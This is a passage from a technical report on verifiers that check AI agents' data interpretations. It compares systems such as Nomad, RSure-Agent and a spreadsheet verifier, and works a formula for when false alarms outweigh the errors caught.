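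Testing for a pattern requires defining it first, for example by setting how many high readings in a row count as a sustained rise. EviRCA's code applies such definitions before the model sees any evidence, whereas a verifier would have to apply them afterwards. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) notes that checking is comparatively easy with databases, because a query either returns a result or fails, and code can inspect the intermediate tables. However, a query that runs without error can still answer the wrong question.

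Causes are much harder to check because, as Kim and colleagues point out, engineers can rarely observe directly which component is faulty or why. A verifier working on a live incident also lacks the recorded answer that a benchmark provides. It can only work out what each explanation predicts and look for readings that contradict it. For example, the healthy readings from docker_002 contradict the explanation that os_018 has a shortage.

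To check an interpretation, a verifier would need to know what each explanation predicts. The rules that improved Gopal and Krishnan's agent contained this kind of knowledge. A verifier told to prefer the earliest anomaly would approve the same mistakes that this instruction caused in their agent.

Sometimes two explanations predict the same readings, as when the evidence fits both network delay and lost packets. Besides "supported" and "contradicted", the verifier should therefore be able to report that the data don't show which explanation is correct. Agents seem to misread data most often when choosing between explanations, which is also when a verifier has the least to check them against.

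### Nomad and the problem with averages

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that checks interpretations. It is part of a system that explores a document collection or database without a specific question and writes reports about what it finds. An explorer agent investigates a hypothesis and submits a finding. The verifier receives only the finding, without its citations or the explorer's reasoning. It splits the finding into smaller claims, searches the same sources again and marks each claim true or false. Any claim it can't settle within its turn limit counts as false.

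The finding's score is the average of its claims' scores. If the score is too low, the explorer receives the verifier's comments and tries again. If no attempt passes, Nomad drops the finding.

In one example, Nomad concluded that expanding the health and care workforce could cushion workers against automation. The verifier rechecked five factual claims, including a projected shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, and found the evidence strong. It accepted the finding with a score of 8 out of 10, but noted that the effect on workers' share of national income was still an inference and would need economic modelling.

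When the verifier averages across claims, a conclusion with enough correct details can pass even if the cause it gives is unsupported. The conclusion about os_018 contains three correct claims and one wrong one, so it scores 75%. One more correct measurement would raise the score to 80%, the same as the finding that Nomad accepted. A diagnosis should pass only if its causal claim passes on its own.

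A fixed rule in code could enforce this, and *FactReview* (2026) suggests that such rules help. Its system checks the claims in scientific papers, partly by running the papers' code. The rate of false support rose from 6.8% to 12.4% when a language model replaced the rules that turn the collected evidence into verdicts, and to 12.7% without the check on experimental design. Omitting the step that runs the code raised the rate less, from 6.5% to 8.0% on the 28 papers that came with code. Checking whether an experiment could support a claim may therefore matter more than reproducing its numbers.

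Jia and colleagues never ran Nomad without its verifier, so they don't show how much the verifier helps. They did try three models in that role, and the choice sometimes made a large difference. When Nomad researched global health on the web, its reports scored 67.8 out of 100 for factual support with o4-mini as the verifier and 39.7 with Gemma 4 31B.

Nomad with its usual verifier scored lower for factual support than OpenAI's o3-deep-research in all four comparisons. This may be because the verifier approves a short finding before Nomad writes the full report. A separate pass checks the report's citations, but the verifier does not check the full report.

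### When a verifier helps and when it hurts

A verifier can also make an agent less reliable, by objecting to correct work. Dastidar gives a simple formula for the balance. Suppose a task has $n$ steps, all of which must be right, and each is right with probability $p$ independently of the others. The agent then completes the task with probability $p^n$. A verifier changes the probability that a step ends up right to

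$$p' = p(1-fb) + (1-p)cr,$$

where

- $c$ is the catch rate, the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags;
- $r$ is the fix rate, the share of those flagged errors that the agent repairs;
- $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct steps that the verifier flags;
- $b$ is the breakage rate, the share of false alarms after which the agent spoils a correct step.

The term $p(1-fb)$ covers correct steps that survive checking, and $(1-p)cr$ covers errors that the verifier catches and the agent repairs. For ten steps with $p = 0.95$, the results are:

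| Verifier | $p'$ | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.950 | 60% |
| $c = 0.20$, $r = 0.75$, no false alarms | 0.958 | 65% |
| The same, with $f = 0.05$ and $b = 0.5$ | 0.934 | 50% |
| $c = 0.80$, $r = 0.75$, no false alarms | 0.980 | 82% |

If this verifier wrongly flags one correct step in twenty, using it is worse than having no verifier. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate affects many of them. The verifier helps only if it fixes more wrong steps than it breaks correct ones, which requires $(1-p)cr > pfb$. With a catch rate of 0.20 and a breakage rate of 0.5, it must flag fewer than about 1.6% of correct steps.

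The limit on false alarms is higher for an agent that makes more mistakes. If the agent misread its data in 11% of steps, a rate compatible with the OpenRCA runs, the limit would rise to about 3.7%.

The formula treats every uncorrected error as fatal, although agents sometimes drop a bad idea on their own. It also uses a single catch rate for all errors, but a verifier will probably catch a miscount far more often than a misidentified cause.

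### What one verifier caught in spreadsheets

Dastidar, the chief executive of Leni, which sells the system, measured the catch rate of 0.20 and the fix rate of 0.75. No outside group has replicated the results, but Dastidar is unusually frank about the paper's weak points and publishes the counts.

The test used 400 spreadsheet tasks. In each one, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a workbook, and ordinary spreadsheet software recalculated every formula. A separate program then read the new values, and a small model that Leni trained for this purpose compared them with the request. If the checking model flagged a problem, Claude tried to fix it.

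The full system solved 91.25% of the tasks, compared with 80.25% for Claude Opus 4.6 with a three-line prompt on a public leaderboard. Better instructions and tools accounted for 9.5 of the 11 percentage points gained, and verification added only 1.5 points, or six tasks. That is smaller than the variation of about three points that Dastidar allows for between runs. However, the six repairs were counted directly in one run, so the count doesn't depend on comparing two runs.

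The verifier examined 397 results:

| | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 357 | 32 |
| Flagged | 0 | 8, of which Claude repaired 6 |

The verifier never flagged correct work, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. But it passed four-fifths of the wrong results, even with freshly recalculated values available. The six repaired workbooks mostly contained formulas whose results differed from what Claude had expected, or formatting errors that appeared only after recalculation. Recalculation doesn't reveal when a formula correctly calculates the wrong thing. Many of the 32 missed errors could be of this kind, but Dastidar hasn't yet sorted them by type.

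The verifier's own contribution is also somewhat uncertain. Claude changed its work and went through a second round of checking in 26 tasks, but the verifier flagged only 8 results, so something else must have prompted some of the changes.

When Claude compared the values itself instead of the small model, the number of repaired tasks fell from six to two. Dastidar concludes that a verifier is useful because it is independent and specialised. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. If the two repaired tasks were among the original six, only four outcomes changed, and all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The small model was also independent and specially trained at once, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Dastidar proposes testing a general model from another company, which would help show which one matters, but has not done so.

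### Checking tools before the agent reads them

In *RSure-Agent*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a verifier for agents that analyse satellite images. They first examined 1,229 existing runs on three benchmarks. Of the tasks that relied on tool results, 22.7% to 41.3% contained a wrong result from a tool that had run normally. In at least 82% of those tasks, the error reached the final answer.

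In RSure-Agent, every tool must return evidence of how it got its result, such as its settings, intermediate results and any gaps in the data. Code first checks that the required information is present and the numbers are valid. The same model that runs the agent then examines the result in a fresh context, without the agent's earlier reasoning. It can accept the result, ask for more evidence or reject it.

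In one task, a tool measured the area of some small vehicles as 507 square metres. The result passed the checks in code, but the model detected that the highlighted region included a swimming pool. The corrected area was 34 square metres.

With GPT-5, verification raised the number of correct answers from about 397 to 426 out of 1,229, as calculated from the published percentages. Giving the verifier each tool's past record on similar tasks added about 17 more correct answers. The tools and the limit on tool calls stayed the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of verification better than Dastidar's headline comparison. But it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the checks in code and how much from the model's check.

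Even with RSure-Agent, 70% to 76% of the tasks with a wrong tool result ended in a wrong answer that matched it, depending on the benchmark. Without verification, 93% to 97% did.

More importantly for misreading, this verifier checks what a tool returned before the agent interprets it. One question asked for the average surface temperature of the Sahara from June to September, but the agent had images only from June to August. The verifier correctly confirmed the average of those images, though that average didn't answer the question. The agent detected that September was missing and tried another method, which also lacked data. It finally followed the benchmark's rule and chose the closest option, but that option was wrong.

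### When the agent checks itself

The simplest verifier is the agent's own model, but early results were discouraging. Dastidar cites *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues found that models largely failed to correct their reasoning without outside information, and that criticising their own answers could make those answers worse.

Newer agents are better at finding their own mistakes, at least when they can run tests. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a command line. The agents tried to check 99.5% of their finished solutions, and when they reported an error, it was real 92.7% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed these checks, and the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they correctly found. The repair rate ranged from 23.7% to 75.7% across models.

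A check without outside data can also help if the model already partly recognises the problem. Dastidar tested Leni's system on 100 questions with made-up premises, such as a method that doesn't exist. A small model had to classify each premise as valid or not before the main model could answer. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system rejected 97% of the false premises, compared with 87% for the model on its own. It also answered all 100 legitimate questions in a separate set. An agent might benefit from having to say whether its evidence supports a proposed cause, but recognising a fictional method is a different skill from interpreting processor loads.

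Tao and Yin asked whether explicit checking is any better than simply trying again. They gave agents 118 questions about small tables and altered a tool's first relevant output, leaving the table itself intact. Each second attempt could therefore read correct data. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Method | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| A second attempt that doesn't see the first answer | 100% | 36 seconds |
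| A second attempt told to check the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist in both attempts | 97% | 40 seconds |

Seeing the first answer appears to have made the second attempt worse, perhaps by influencing it. But the automatic scoring may explain part of the difference. When two people graded the runs for 20 of the tasks, they marked the agent told to check its answer correct every time, although the scoring program had given it 80%. The results show no advantage for checking over a plain retry, but they don't establish that checking is worse.

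Access to correct data seems to matter more than the instruction to retry or review. In a controlled test, 24 questions were each tried twice with each method. When the new data were correct, retrying gave the right answer in all 48 attempts and reviewing in 47. When all the relevant data were corrupted, neither method ever gave the right answer.

When an agent misreads correct data, rereading the same figures provides no new evidence. Rereading will help if the agent made a random slip, but probably not if it tends to misread such figures. To correct that tendency, a verifier has to add information, such as the figures for a neighbouring pod or a rule about what a reading means.

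### Errors that two models share

Using a different model as the verifier doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. In EviRCA, Wang and colleagues ran two models whose errors largely overlapped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 188 of the 335 incidents, and Qwen3.7-Plus got only 11 of those right. Qwen also failed on 22 incidents that DeepSeek had got right. A system that replaced DeepSeek's answer with Qwen's whenever they disagreed would therefore gain 11 correct diagnoses and lose 22.

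A verifier only has to notice that something is wrong, which may be easier than finding the right answer. Even if the verifier and the agent are both wrong, different answers would reveal a disagreement. But when two models agree after reading the same prepared evidence, their agreement is weak confirmation.

Two models can also make the same error because they share tools. Nomad's explorer and verifier use the same search tools, which rely on language models to write queries and summarise the results. A tool that misreads a database table for the explorer could misread it again for the verifier. The verifier could avoid this source of error by reading the original rows, although it could still misinterpret them.

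### False alarms and rejected guesses

*Veritas* (2026), a system that generates verifiers for agent tasks, shows that a badly designed verifier can reject correct work. On a benchmark of dialogues, the full system scored 0.787 for agreement with the correct verdicts. Without the part that turns evidence and rules into verdicts, it wrote more tests, rejected more correct work and scored only 0.250. An ordinary coding agent doing the same job scored 0.563. Removing only the domain rules, which the task descriptions don't state, lowered the full system's score to 0.472, so a verifier evidently needs knowledge of the subject as well as access to the evidence.

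In root-cause analysis, a strict verifier would also have good reason to reject some correct diagnoses. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, agents sometimes named the right component and cause without collecting complete evidence. A verifier that required complete evidence would return all of these diagnoses to the agent, and if the agent couldn't find the missing evidence, a correct answer would become "undetermined". OpenRCA would score that as a failure. But for an engineer about to restart a production database, it could be more useful to know that the diagnosis is a guess than to have the diagnosis.

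Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a verifier. A fair test would count how many unsupported conclusions the verifier blocked, how many supported ones it blocked, and how often the agent found better evidence after an objection.

### When to add one

Verification doesn't have to add much time or expense. On one satellite benchmark, RSure-Agent used 19% more tokens than the same agent without verification and took 4% longer on average. Another method, in which the agent answered first and then checked its answer with tools, used 64% more tokens and was slightly less accurate than RSure-Agent. Dastidar estimates that each call to Leni's small verifier costs about a tenth as much as a call to a leading model, though training it required years of company data.

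*Analytical Search* (2026) proposes that systems for answering analytical questions skip or reduce verification when confidence is already high, such as when one simple database operation can answer the question. That makes sense when a model does the checking. But agents can misread simple results too, as the shop assistant did when it miscounted its T-shirt options. Code can compare a stated number with the tool's output with very little computation, so checks on values are worth adding wherever code can do them.

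A verifier is worth using to check the agent's diagnosis of a cause if wrong diagnoses are common and have serious consequences, and the data can distinguish between the likely explanations. It should have its own access to the raw data and a list of the readings that would count against each explanation. If the data can't distinguish between them, the verifier can still pass the incident to an engineer and stop the agent from presenting a guess as a finding.

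A team that can't check everything could start with runs in which retrieval went wrong, since the industrial maintenance agents hallucinated about twice as often in those runs.

Before relying on a verifier, the team could replay past incidents with known causes and measure how many wrong claims it catches and how many correct ones it flags. This takes a fair amount of data. In the ten-step example, the verifier does more harm than good if its false-alarm rate is above 1.6%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit, the team would have to test it on about 190 correct steps and get no false alarms. The team could run the same test on Kim and colleagues' run records, with people labelling each claim without knowing the recorded cause. That would give the first direct estimate of how many misreadings a verifier can catch.
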